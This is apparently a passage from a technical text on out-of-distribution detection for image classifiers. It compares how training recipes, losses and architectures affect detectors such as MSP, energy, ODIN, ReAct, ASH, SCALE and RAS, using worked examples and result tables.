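Much of the support for this assumption comes from open-set recognition, a close relative of OOD detection in which the unknown pictures usually come from held-out classes of the same dataset. For example, a researcher might train a classifier on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and use the other four as unknowns. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that accuracy on the known classes and detection of the unknown ones were highly correlated across different losses and architectures. When they used newer training techniques to make an ordinary classifier more accurate, its detection improved too. Krumpl and colleagues cite a similar finding by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, who used MSP on many pretrained networks.

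There is a simple reason to expect some benefit. Classifiers tend to be unsure about the pictures they get wrong, so MSP gives many misclassified ID pictures scores as low as those of OOD pictures. A more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer. If $a$ is the accuracy, the AUROC is a weighted average over correctly and wrongly labelled ID pictures:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

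For MSP, Krumpl and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.907 when OOD pictures were compared with correctly labelled ones and 0.677 when they were compared with wrongly labelled ones. If these two values stay fixed, raising accuracy from 76% to 81% raises the overall AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.863. Detectors that use features gain even less because their two values are closer together. For KNN, which measures the distance to nearby training pictures in feature space, the values were 0.891 and 0.840. For GRAM, which uses statistics of the activations in several layers, both were 0.897, so accuracy as such makes no difference.

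The two values do not stay fixed, because changes that make a classifier more accurate also change its logits and features. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found that accuracy and detection rose together on small datasets, but that more accurate classifiers did worse at detection on large ones. The trend lines rest on only a few training methods, some of which used outliers, so they suggest this pattern but do not prove it.

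### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl and colleagues ran a much larger test with their 56 classifiers. All were ResNet-50s, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet, so differences in architecture or size could not explain the results. They included the original ResNet-50, which is 76.19% accurate, and versions trained with data augmentation, contrastive or self-supervised learning, newer general-purpose training recipes, or adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to mislead the network. None were trained specifically for OOD detection.

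They paired every classifier with all 21 detectors and used eight OOD datasets: two near, three far, two "extreme" sets of digits and clothing, and one of synthetic pictures. Among classifiers no more accurate than the original network, detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Among more accurate classifiers the correlation was −0.082, and over the whole range it was 0.04. Detection rose and then fell with accuracy in all four groups of OOD data, and also when they used FPR95 instead of AUROC.

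Both halves of this pattern are weak evidence about the effect of accuracy itself. Most of the classifiers below 76.19% had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy and also brings the logits closer together, so the rise may show only that strong adversarial training damages both classification and OOD detection. Above 76.19%, the slight downward trend matters less than the large differences between classifiers of similar accuracy. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all detectors and OOD datasets. "timm" and "TorchVision" are software libraries that publish training recipes.

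| Training | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv1 (self-supervised) | 75.3% | 0.875 |
| timm A3 | 77.5% | 0.791 |
| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 0.895 |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 0.841 |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.897 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.797 |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 0.867 |
| timm A1 | 80.1% | 0.847 |
| timm A1h | 80.2% | 0.757 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 0.743 |

Four of these classifiers have accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other, at about 77.5%, but their mean AUROCs range from 0.79 to 0.90. The A1 and A1h recipes give almost identical accuracy but differ by 0.09 in AUROC. The most accurate of the 56 classifiers, TorchVision 2, is among the worst for detection.

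Calibration is no better a predictor of how well out-of-distribution detection will work. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The rank correlation between calibration error and AUROC was only −0.17, and it was almost entirely due to the adversarially trained networks.

### What the recipes do to logits and features

Several techniques raise accuracy partly by stopping the network from becoming too confident. Ordinary training sets a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Softmax outputs never quite reach these values, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows.

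Label smoothing sets softer targets. With $K$ classes and a smoothing strength $\epsilon$, the correct class gets $1 - \epsilon + \epsilon/K$ and each other class gets $\epsilon/K$. The loss is smallest when the probabilities equal these targets, which happens when the correct logit leads the others by

$$\log\left(\frac{K(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon} + 1\right)$$

For the cat, dog and truck classifier, label smoothing with $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives the lowest loss when the correct logit leads the others by 3.3. The aeroplane's "truck" logit led by 3.0, so it may be hard to tell from real trucks if label smoothing holds their lead near 3.3. It would stand out more if a network trained without label smoothing gave real trucks a lead of 10, as it might. Retraining would change the aeroplane's logits too, however. Shrinking all scores alike does no harm, because AUROC depends only on their order, but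 detection gets worse when the scores of ID pictures move towards those of OOD pictures.

MixUp blends two training pictures and their labels. A blend of 70% dog and 30% cat has targets of 0.7 and 0.3, and the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the "dog" logit is only 0.85 higher than the "cat" logit. CutMix pastes part of one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines both with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and a running average of the network's weights.

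Krumpl and colleagues compared the features of networks trained in these ways with those of the original ResNet-50. MixUp made the feature vectors shorter, less varied and spread over fewer effective dimensions. CutMix had slightly stronger effects. Under TorchVision 2, the vectors' length and variation collapsed, and the share of features close to zero rose more than a hundredfold. The next table gives the FPR95 of two detectors with ImageNet as ID and iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, as OOD.

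| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

The maximum logit performs worse because the ID and OOD logits overlap more. ReAct, which clips unusually high activations before computing a score, declines even more. It relies on a pattern in plainly trained networks, where OOD pictures produce activations that are lower on average but more uneven than those of ID pictures. As the recipes change this pattern, ReAct goes from clearly better than the maximum logit to worse. Krumpl and colleagues retuned ReAct's clipping level for each network, so outdated settings can't explain the decline. Detectors that use distances or broader statistics of the features declined less because they depend less on the size of particular activations.

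MixUp had a similar effect on a much smaller classifier. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it. MixUp raised accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8%, but over six other datasets it lowered the average AUROC of every score below:

| Score | Other datasets, plain | Other datasets, MixUp | Held-out classes, plain | Held-out classes, MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.934 | 0.878 | 0.889 | 0.891 |
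| Maximum logit | 0.944 | 0.866 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Energy | 0.945 | 0.835 | 0.903 | 0.906 |

On the other datasets, MixUp reversed the ranking of the three scores. The energy score went from best to worst, so a builder who picked it based on results from plain networks would have chosen wrongly. But on the open-set tests, where the held-out classes came from the same dataset, MixUp helped slightly. This may partly explain why Vaze and colleagues found that better training improved detection. It can't be the full explanation, because Krumpl and colleagues saw the decline on near-OOD pictures too.

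### Detectors that suit many classifiers

Krumpl and colleagues also divided the variation in AUROC among its possible causes. The type of OOD image accounted for 34%, the classifier alone for 10% and the detector alone for 7%. The pairing of classifier and detector accounted for 21%, more than the two separate effects combined. When they left out the near-OOD sets, on which nearly all detectors struggle, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

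Detectors that modify activations, such as SCALE, ASH and ReAct, did best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50. Researchers usually develop and test detectors on that network, so published rankings probably overrate these methods. SCALE still had the best average rank over all 56 classifiers, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied widely between classifiers. GRAM had an average rank of 6.54 and varied less. Its AUROC was on average 1.7 percentage points lower on the other classifiers than on the original network. The drop was 2.2 points for fDBD, which measures distances to the boundaries between classes. KNN and RMDS, another distance score, were also fairly stable.

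The detection performance of KLM, a score computed from the class probabilities, did not decline at high classifier accuracy, but KLM was among the weaker detectors throughout, so stability alone isn't enough reason to choose a detector.

The choice of classifier often mattered most for OOD pictures that ought to be easy to detect, such as those in the extreme and synthetic sets. A detector that performs consistently on near-OOD pictures may fail on handwritten digits when the classifier's training recipe changes. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the classifier's last layers may discard the simple visual information that distinguishes these easy pictures. GRAM also uses earlier layers, which may be why it did well on them.

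### The choice of loss

Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, but other losses are possible. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained ResNet-18s with cross-entropy and three other losses, five times with each.

Prototype loss learns a typical point $m_k$ in feature space for each class and turns distances into probabilities. With $D$ for squared distance and $\tau$ for a scale, the probability of class $k$ is

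$$p_k = \frac{\exp(-\tau D(e, m_k))}{\sum_j \exp(-\tau D(e, m_j))}$$

The loss is the cross-entropy of these probabilities plus a term that pulls each picture's features $e$ towards its own prototype.

Triplet loss compares a picture $a$ with a picture $p$ of the same class and a picture $n$ of a different class. Its value is $\max(0, D(a,p) - D(a,n) + 1)$, where $D$ is distance, so the loss is zero when $n$ is at least 1 further from $a$ than $p$ is. The trained network gives a new picture the label of the nearest training picture and uses the distance between the two as the detection score. A smaller distance means the new picture is more like the training data.

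Average precision loss treats classification as ranking. Suppose a batch contains two dogs, and sorting it by the network's "dog" score puts them first and third. The precision is 1 at the first dog and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83 and the loss for that class is 0.17.

| ID dataset and loss | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 95.0% | 0.882 | 0.910 |
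| CIFAR-10, prototype | 95.1% | 0.879 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10, triplet | 93.6% | 0.889 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-10, average precision | 94.9% | 0.888 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 77.1% | 0.809 | 0.805 |
| CIFAR-100, prototype | 78.2% | 0.800 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-100, triplet | 69.0% | 0.770 | 0.805 |
| CIFAR-100, average precision | 77.2% | 0.793 | 0.777 |
| ImageNet-200, cross-entropy | 86.7% | 0.835 | 0.912 |
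| ImageNet-200, prototype | 86.1% | 0.808 | 0.897 |
| ImageNet-200, triplet | 68.1% | 0.744 | 0.847 |
| ImageNet-200, average precision | 86.7% | 0.825 | 0.905 |

Accuracy was again a poor predictor of OOD detection. On CIFAR-100, the prototype network was the most accurate, but the cross-entropy network was better at detection. The triplet network was eight percentage points less accurate than the cross-entropy network but detected far-OOD images just as well. It did badly on ImageNet-200, perhaps because useful triplets are harder to find among many varied classes.

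Cross-entropy is the safest default here, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because Genç and colleagues chose a score to suit each loss. They used the distance to the nearest training picture for triplet loss, and MSP or the entropy of the class probabilities for the others. They did not try stronger post-hoc detectors, so a prototype network might do better with a distance score than it did in their tests.

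Results on small datasets can also mislead a builder about losses designed for unknown classes. One such loss, ARPL, pushes the features of known classes away from learned "reciprocal points". In Wang and colleagues' small-scale tests, an extended version raised the maximum logit's average AUROC on held-out classes from 0.903 to 0.923. In larger tests, with ImageNet and a dataset of bird species, it lowered the average from 0.807 to 0.784.

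### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Changing the architecture also changes which detectors do best. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, with a vision transformer (ViT), which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. They fine-tuned the ViT for the task after it had been pretrained on a large collection of pictures. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet.

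They compared out-of-distribution images only with in-distribution images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so that a detector got no credit for flagging misclassified ones. For each setting, they then identified the detectors that were statistically tied for best.

Scores based on class probabilities were best at finding ordinary mistakes on both networks, but the best scores for detecting OOD images depended on the network. On VGG-13, the energy score, the maximum logit and NNGuide, which uses nearest neighbours, did well on near-OOD data, while NNGuide, fDBD and the cosine score of Nguyen and colleagues did best on more distant data. On the transformer, the cosine score was much less prominent on distant data. GradNorm, which uses gradients, and a method that reconstructs the features from their main directions of variation were often among the best, and probability scores remained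 competitive. GradNorm was one of the weaker detectors on Krumpl and colleagues' ResNet-50s.

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the learned features matter more than how sophisticated the score is. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the two networks also differ in size and pretraining. The transformer may have seen some of the OOD classes before fine-tuning, which they did not check exhaustively. The groups of tied detectors also don't show how large the differences were.

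Krumpl and colleagues avoided the problem of prior exposure in a smaller test of four ViT-B/16 transformers trained only on ImageNet. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets, but detection was no better. KNN, RMDS and GRAM still performed fairly well, while detectors that modify activations performed much worse than they had with the ResNets. Four networks are too few to show which kind of transformer is best, but the results suggest that the leading detectors for convolutional networks are a risky choice for a transformer.

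Pretraining can also make accuracy a less reliable predictor of detection performance. Wang and colleagues included CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text. CLIP fitted the relation between accuracy and detection that they had found for other networks when it was given a new linear layer on its frozen features, but not when it was fully fine-tuned or used without further training.

A builder who trains with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, can leave it on after training and combine several predictions for each picture. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier ran 50 passes per picture, which made mistakes harder to find on CIFAR-10, with its ten classes, but easier on TinyImageNet, with its 200. This takes much more computation, since the classifier has to process every picture 50 times.

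### Choosing the pair

A builder should use accuracy to draw up a shortlist and then choose the classifier and detector together.

1. Set a minimum accuracy for the task, measured on degraded pictures too if the system will receive them, and keep perhaps five classifiers that meet it. At least one should have plain cross-entropy training without MixUp, CutMix or label smoothing, even if it is slightly less accurate than the others.
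2. Pick about five detectors that use different information, for example MSP, the maximum logit, KNN, GRAM and SCALE.
3. Fit each detector to each classifier, including its stored statistics and settings. Five of each make 25 pairs, but no classifier needs retraining, and for many detectors the builder can compute the logits and features once per classifier and reuse them.
4. Compare the pairs on near-OOD and far-OOD pictures separately, using pictures like those the system will receive. Vaze and colleagues found that the choice of unknown classes changes the difficulty much more than their number does.
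5. Test the winning pair again on new pictures. The best of 25 results is likely to be partly luck.

The most accurate classifier is sometimes not the one that gives the best detection. TorchVision 2 makes about five fewer mistakes per 100 ID pictures than the original ResNet-50, which may matter more than good detection if unknown pictures are very rare. If they are common, the less accurate classifier may well be the better choice.

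A builder with no OOD pictures can't run this comparison and has to choose a detector based on how the classifier was trained. For a plainly trained convolutional network, the top detectors on established benchmarks are a reasonable choice. For a transformer or a network trained with heavy regularisation, KNN, RMDS or GRAM is safer.

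## Computing a score from the classifier's outputs

Some formulas for the detection score use only the differences between the logits, and others also use their overall level. More elaborate methods change the features before the last layer, recompute the logits and then apply one of these formulas.

### MSP, maximum logit and energy

Suppose the classifier of cats, dogs and trucks receives three pictures. A cat gives logits of 6, 1 and 0. A page of handwriting gives 2.2, 1.9 and 1.5. A raccoon gives 5.5, 0.5 and 0, so the classifier labels it a cat with almost as much confidence as it labels the real cat.

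Three common scores are

$$s_{\text{MSP}} = \max_k p_k, \qquad s_{\text{logit}} = \max_k z_k, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) defines the maximum logit as the largest output before the softmax. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduces the energy score, which is the energy $E(x)$ from the fine-tuning loss described earlier with its sign reversed, so a higher score means the input is more like the training data. For the cat, the exponentials of the logits are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1. The MSP is 403.4/407.1, or 0.99, and the energy score is the logarithm of 407.1, or 6.01.

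| Picture | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (ID) | 6, 1, 0 | 0.99 | 6.0 | 6.01 |
| Handwriting (OOD) | 2.2, 1.9, 1.5 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 3.01 |
| Raccoon (OOD) | 5.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.99 | 5.5 | 5.51 |

With a threshold of 0.9 for MSP, or 5 for the other two scores, the pipeline rejects the handwriting and accepts the raccoon. An energy threshold of 5.75 would reject the raccoon, but also every image of a cat, dog or truck that scores below it. If the raccoon and the cat had identical logits, any formula applied to those logits would give them the same score, so changing the formula cannot remove every confident error.

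Liu and colleagues' case against MSP rests on a simple identity:

$$\log s_{\text{MSP}} = s_{\text{logit}} - s_{\text{energy}}$$

The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be higher for known pictures, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference that would help distinguish them from unfamiliar ones. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

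The identity also shows that the energy score is close to the maximum logit. The difference is $-\log s_{\text{MSP}}$, which grows as the classifier becomes less sure. It is 0.01 for the cat and 0.81 for the handwriting, and is at most $\log K$, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand. An ambiguous picture can therefore have a high energy score. For example, a picture of an animal that could be a cat or a dog, with logits of 6, 5.9 and 0, has an MSP of only 0.52 but an energy score of 6.65, higher than that of the clear cat. This is reasonable for a detector of unknown classes, since the animal belongs to a known class, but it makes the energy score a poor guide to whether the label is right.

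Each training step raises the correct logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers every other logit $j$ in proportion to $p_j$. From this, Liu and colleagues conclude that training raises the energy scores of ID pictures overall, which describes a tendency. They also describe energy as aligned with the probability density of the data, which is too strong for a classifier trained only with cross-entropy. That loss depends only on the differences between the logits and does not fix their overall level, so how useful the level is depends on the training recipe, as the results for MixUp and TorchVision 2 showed.

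For a CIFAR-10 classifier with standard training, replacing MSP with energy reduced the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On texture images, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8% while AUROC worsened from 0.885 to 0.852.

### ODIN's temperature and altered picture

ODIN keeps the softmax but changes what goes into it. Liang and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature $T$:

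$$s_T(x) = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is MSP. At $T = 10$ the cat scores 0.464, the raccoon 0.458 and the handwriting 0.344. The gap between cat and raccoon is still small, but it has grown from 0.002 to 0.006. For a large temperature the score is approximately

$$s_T(x) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{K\,T}$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. The ranking of pictures then depends on how far the top logit exceeds the average of all the logits, whereas ordinary MSP depends mostly on its closest rivals.

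The other change is to the picture itself. The detector runs the picture through the network, works backwards to find how each pixel value affects $\log s_T$, and moves every pixel value a small step $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log s_T(x)\right)$$

It then runs the altered picture through the network and uses $s_T(\tilde x)$ as the detection score. For a small step, $\log s_T$ rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. This helps if the score is steeper around known pictures, as Liang and colleagues found it tends to be. Suppose the absolute slopes sum to 40 for the cat and 10 for the raccoon, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.002. The cat's score rises from 0.464 to 0.503 and the raccoon's from 0.458 to 0.467, so the gap becomes six times as wide.

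How much this helps depends on the network. The fall in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%, described earlier, was for a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones. On the same OOD pictures, the FPR95 of a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) reported an average FPR95 of 67.0% for MSP, 56.5% for ODIN and 58.4% for energy on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Energy came within two percentage points of ODIN, with no settings to tune and no second run through the network.

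### Clipping, pruning and scaling

ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the features and pass them through the last layer again, usually to compute an energy score. To follow the steps, imagine a last layer with five features and no added constants. The "cat" logit is $e_1 + e_2 + e_3$, the "dog" logit is $0.5e_3 + e_4$ and the "truck" logit is $e_5$. These features give the logits above:

| Picture | $e_1$ | $e_2$ | $e_3$ | $e_4$ | $e_5$ |
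|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raccoon | 4.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Handwriting | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The "cat" logit for the cat has three moderate contributions, but for the raccoon it comes mostly from one very strong activation. Sun and colleagues found isolated peaks like this in the features that an ImageNet ResNet-50 computes for OOD pictures.

**ReAct** replaces each feature with $\bar e_j = \min(e_j, c)$ and computes new logits $W\bar e + b$. With $c = 2.5$, the features of the cat and the handwriting don't change. The raccoon's $e_1$ falls from 4.7 to 2.5, and its "cat" logit falls from 5.5 to 3.3. Its energy score becomes 3.39, so a threshold of 5 now rejects it.

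Sun and colleagues set $c$ at the 90th percentile of activations on ID pictures. They chose that percentile using images of random noise, so the method needed no real OOD pictures for tuning. They attribute the peaks partly to batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using averages stored during training that do not fit OOD pictures. When they recomputed the averages from a batch of OOD pictures, the peaks disappeared and the AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 0.900 to 0.996, compared with 0.962 for ReAct. Batch normalisation cannot be the whole cause, because networks with other kinds of normalisation had similar peaks and also benefited from clipping.

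**ASH**, short for activation shaping, discards weak activations instead. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe three versions. All of them set the lowest $p$ per cent of a picture's activations to zero. ASH-P stops there, ASH-B gives all the survivors one shared value, and ASH-S multiplies them by $\exp(r)$, where

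$$r = \frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the surviving activations}}$$

Suppose ASH-S keeps the top two of the five features. The cat's top two add up to 4.5 out of a total of 6, so $r$ is 1.33 and the multiplier is 3.79. Pruning reduces its "cat" logit to 4.5, and scaling raises it to 17.07. The raccoon's top two add up to 5.5 out of 5.6, so its multiplier is only 2.77 and its "cat" logit rises to 15.22.

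**SCALE** uses the same multiplier but keeps all the features. The cat's logit becomes 6 × 3.79, or 22.76, while the raccoon's is again 15.22. Pruning had removed a quarter of the cat's "cat" logit and none of the raccoon's, so skipping that step widens the gap. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this argument by modeling the activations as normal distributions with the negative values set to zero. If the mean divided by the standard deviation is higher for ID than for OOD pictures, then at suitable percentiles ID pictures lose a larger share of their activation to pruning, which brings the ID and OOD scores closer together, whereas scaling separates them.

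The evidence for this argument is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that pruning alone steadily lowered AUROC, but Djurisic and colleagues found that it reduced the average FPR95 on ImageNet from 58.4% to 50.3%. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) found that the condition on the mean and standard deviation failed in three of four standard test setups. In those setups, pruning separated the pictures better than scaling did over a broad range of percentiles. The percentile therefore needs tuning, normally with OOD pictures.

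Djurisic and colleagues pruned 65% of the activations and replaced the rest with random numbers between 0 and 10. The average FPR95 was 45.4%, still better than the energy score achieved on the original features. This suggests that much of the information lies in which features are strong, and that the size of the activations matters less than one would expect.

### Ranked Activation Shift and the failure of scaling

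Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) keeps the rank order of a picture's activations but replaces their values. Before use, the builder passes ID pictures through the network, sorts each picture's activations from highest to lowest, and averages the sorted lists to get a reference profile $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$. For a new picture, the detector replaces the highest activation with $\mu_1$, the second highest with $\mu_2$, and so on, then recomputes the logits.

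Let the profile be 2.5, 2, 1.5, 0 and 0, which happens to match the cat. The raccoon's strongest features are $e_1$, $e_3$ and $e_4$, in that order, so its features become 2.5, 0, 2, 1.5 and 0. Its logits change from 5.5, 0.5 and 0 to 4.5, 2.5 and 0, because $e_1$ has shrunk and $e_4$, which was a faint sign of a dog, has grown from 0.1 to 1.5.

| Energy score after | Cat | Raccoon | Handwriting |
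|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.01 | 5.51 | 3.01 |
| ReAct | 6.01 | 3.39 | 3.01 |
| ASH-S | 17.07 | 15.22 | 9.30 |
| SCALE | 22.76 | 15.22 | 12.35 |
| RAS | 6.01 | 4.64 | 3.18 |

The methods produce scores on different scales, so each needs its own threshold. The example favors these methods because the raccoon has exactly the irregularity that they correct. If its features resembled the cat's in both size and order, every method would accept it as in-distribution.

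RAS makes unknown pictures look more like known ones, but Guglielmo and Masana found that it helps mainly by reducing the spread of the energy scores, for both ID and OOD pictures, and much less by moving their averages apart. On ImageNet, AUROC rose by an average of 2.0 percentage points when activations were only lowered towards the profile, 2.2 when they were only raised, and 2.9 with both changes. But RAS lowered AUROC by 0.8 points on SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset, and by 3.0 on house numbers with CIFAR-10 as ID.

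RAS has a clearer advantage on networks with negative features. A ResNet sets negative features to zero, so the sum of all activations is at least as large as the sum of the surviving activations, and $r$ is at least 1. Many newer networks skip this step. The total can then be small or negative, and $r$ no longer measures what it was designed to. If the cat's two zeros were −2 and −3 instead, its total would be 1, $r$ would be 0.22 and the multiplier would be 1.25. SCALE would then give the cat an energy score of about 7.5, half the raccoon's 15.2.

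Guglielmo and Masana saw this failure on real networks. The table gives their AUROCs with ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset. Of the five networks, only the ResNet-50 rectifies its final features.

| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.840 | 0.768 | 0.694 | 0.594 | 0.724 |
| ReAct | 0.872 | 0.843 | 0.779 | 0.809 | 0.791 |
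| ASH-S | 0.897 | 0.562 | 0.326 | 0.269 | 0.227 |
| SCALE | 0.904 | 0.591 | 0.601 | 0.652 | 0.686 |
| RAS | 0.866 | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.849 | 0.815 |

On the transformer, ASH-S puts 77% of pairs in the wrong order, which is far worse than guessing. SCALE does worse than the plain energy score on three of the four networks with negative features. RAS has no settings to tune, whereas Guglielmo and Masana used OOD pictures to choose the best settings for the methods they compared it with. They state that RAS did best in all but one of eight combinations of dataset and network, which is true by FPR95, but by AUROC it did best in five.

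### Taking the label from the unedited path

Editing a network's features to improve the detection score can reduce classification accuracy if the classifier also uses the edited features to predict the label. Djurisic and colleagues report that ReAct, which clips features, reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 73.75% when used this way. Sun and colleagues, who introduced ReAct, started from 75.08%, which makes the loss 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.4. In Xu and colleagues' later comparison, which used different settings, accuracy fell from 76.18% to 75.58% with ReAct and to 75.51% with ASH-S.

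Stronger edits reduce accuracy more, so a single path requires a compromise between accuracy and detection. Clipping at the 99th percentile left accuracy at 75.12% but gave an FPR95 of 44.6%. Clipping at the 90th gave the best FPR95, 31.4%, but lowered accuracy to 73.75%. With ASH-S, accuracy was 76.01% after pruning 65% of the activations, 74.98% after 90% and 64.98% after 99%.

The builder can avoid this loss by computing the label and the score separately, as Sun and colleagues suggest. The network computes the features once, then passes them through the last layer twice, unchanged to get the label and edited to get the score. The edit doesn't affect the label, so the builder can choose it solely to improve detection.

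On a single path, SCALE can change the label, because it multiplies the features but not the constants $b$ in the last layer. Xu and colleagues say the label is guaranteed to stay the same because all the features are multiplied by the same positive number, but this overlooks the constants. Suppose the features contribute 3.0 to "cat" and 3.2 to "dog", and the constants are 0.3 and 0. The original logits are 3.3 and 3.2, so the label is "cat". With a multiplier of 3, they become 9.3 and 9.6, and the label changes to "dog". Such cases must be rare or cancel out, since measured accuracy stayed at 76.18%, but only the unedited path rules them out. RAS also changes some labels. It lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.17% to 76.04%, a small loss that a builder can avoid by taking the label from the unedited path.

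Djurisic and colleagues object to separating the two tasks. A good pipeline, in their view, should not need a "cumbersome parallel setup" for classification and detection. For an edit to the final features, the cost hardly supports the objection. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so running the last layer again takes

$$2{,}048 \times 1{,}000 = 2{,}048{,}000$$

multiplications. The whole network needs roughly four billion for a picture of standard size, which makes the extra cost about 0.05%. The network's first layer alone needs about 118 million, almost sixty times as many as the last. ASH with 90% pruning leaves only some 205 features to multiply. SCALE does not need a second pass through the layer at all, because its new logits follow directly from the old ones:

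$$\bar z = \exp(r)\,(z - b) + b$$

Separate passes for classification and detection require more extra computation when the edit comes earlier. ODIN alters the input image, so it needs two full forward passes and a backward pass, roughly three times the computation of the plain classifier. An edit in the middle of the network means repeating all the later layers. Using a single edited pass for both tasks avoids this repetition, but it is even less attractive for early edits than for late ones. When Djurisic and colleagues pruned 90% of the activations in the first block of a ResNet-50, accuracy fell to 28.6% and detection was also poor.

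Using two paths adds some code, since the program has to return a label and a score from different logits. But it removes the trade-off between accuracy and detection that Djurisic and colleagues use to compare ASH with other methods.

### From the early ImageNet results to current ones

The early comparisons suggested rapid progress, but they had no near-OOD pictures and used a ResNet-50, which suits edits like ReAct and ASH unusually well. The OOD pictures showed plants and animals, scenes, places and textures. The average FPR95 was 67.0% with MSP and 58.4% with energy. ReAct lowered it to 31.4% in 2021, and in 2022 it fell to 22.7% with ASH-B and 22.8% with ASH-S.

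In 2023, Xu and colleagues reported results separately for near-OOD and far-OOD images. AUROC rose from 0.895 with the energy score to 0.965 with SCALE on far-OOD images, but only from 0.759 to 0.814 on near-OOD images.

*AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025; latest version January 2026) compared these methods on eight ImageNet networks, six convolutional networks and two transformers, one of which is Swin-B. The AdaSCALE method varies SCALE's percentile from picture to picture. It slightly changes a few unimportant pixel values and measures how much the strongest activations shift. They tend to shift more for OOD pictures, which therefore get a lower percentile and a smaller multiplier. The table gives AUROC because FPR95 has conflicting definitions.

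| Method | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | Swin-B, far | All eight, near | All eight, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.602 | 0.841 | 0.820 | 0.703 | 0.851 |
| Maximum logit | 0.646 | 0.882 | 0.734 | 0.711 | 0.856 |
| Energy | 0.645 | 0.881 | 0.640 | 0.697 | 0.833 |
| ReAct | 0.688 | 0.930 | 0.848 | 0.725 | 0.877 |
| ASH | 0.713 | 0.944 | 0.432 | 0.611 | 0.744 |
| SCALE | 0.742 | 0.954 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.841 |
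| AdaSCALE | 0.790 | 0.961 | 0.871 | 0.805 | 0.927 |

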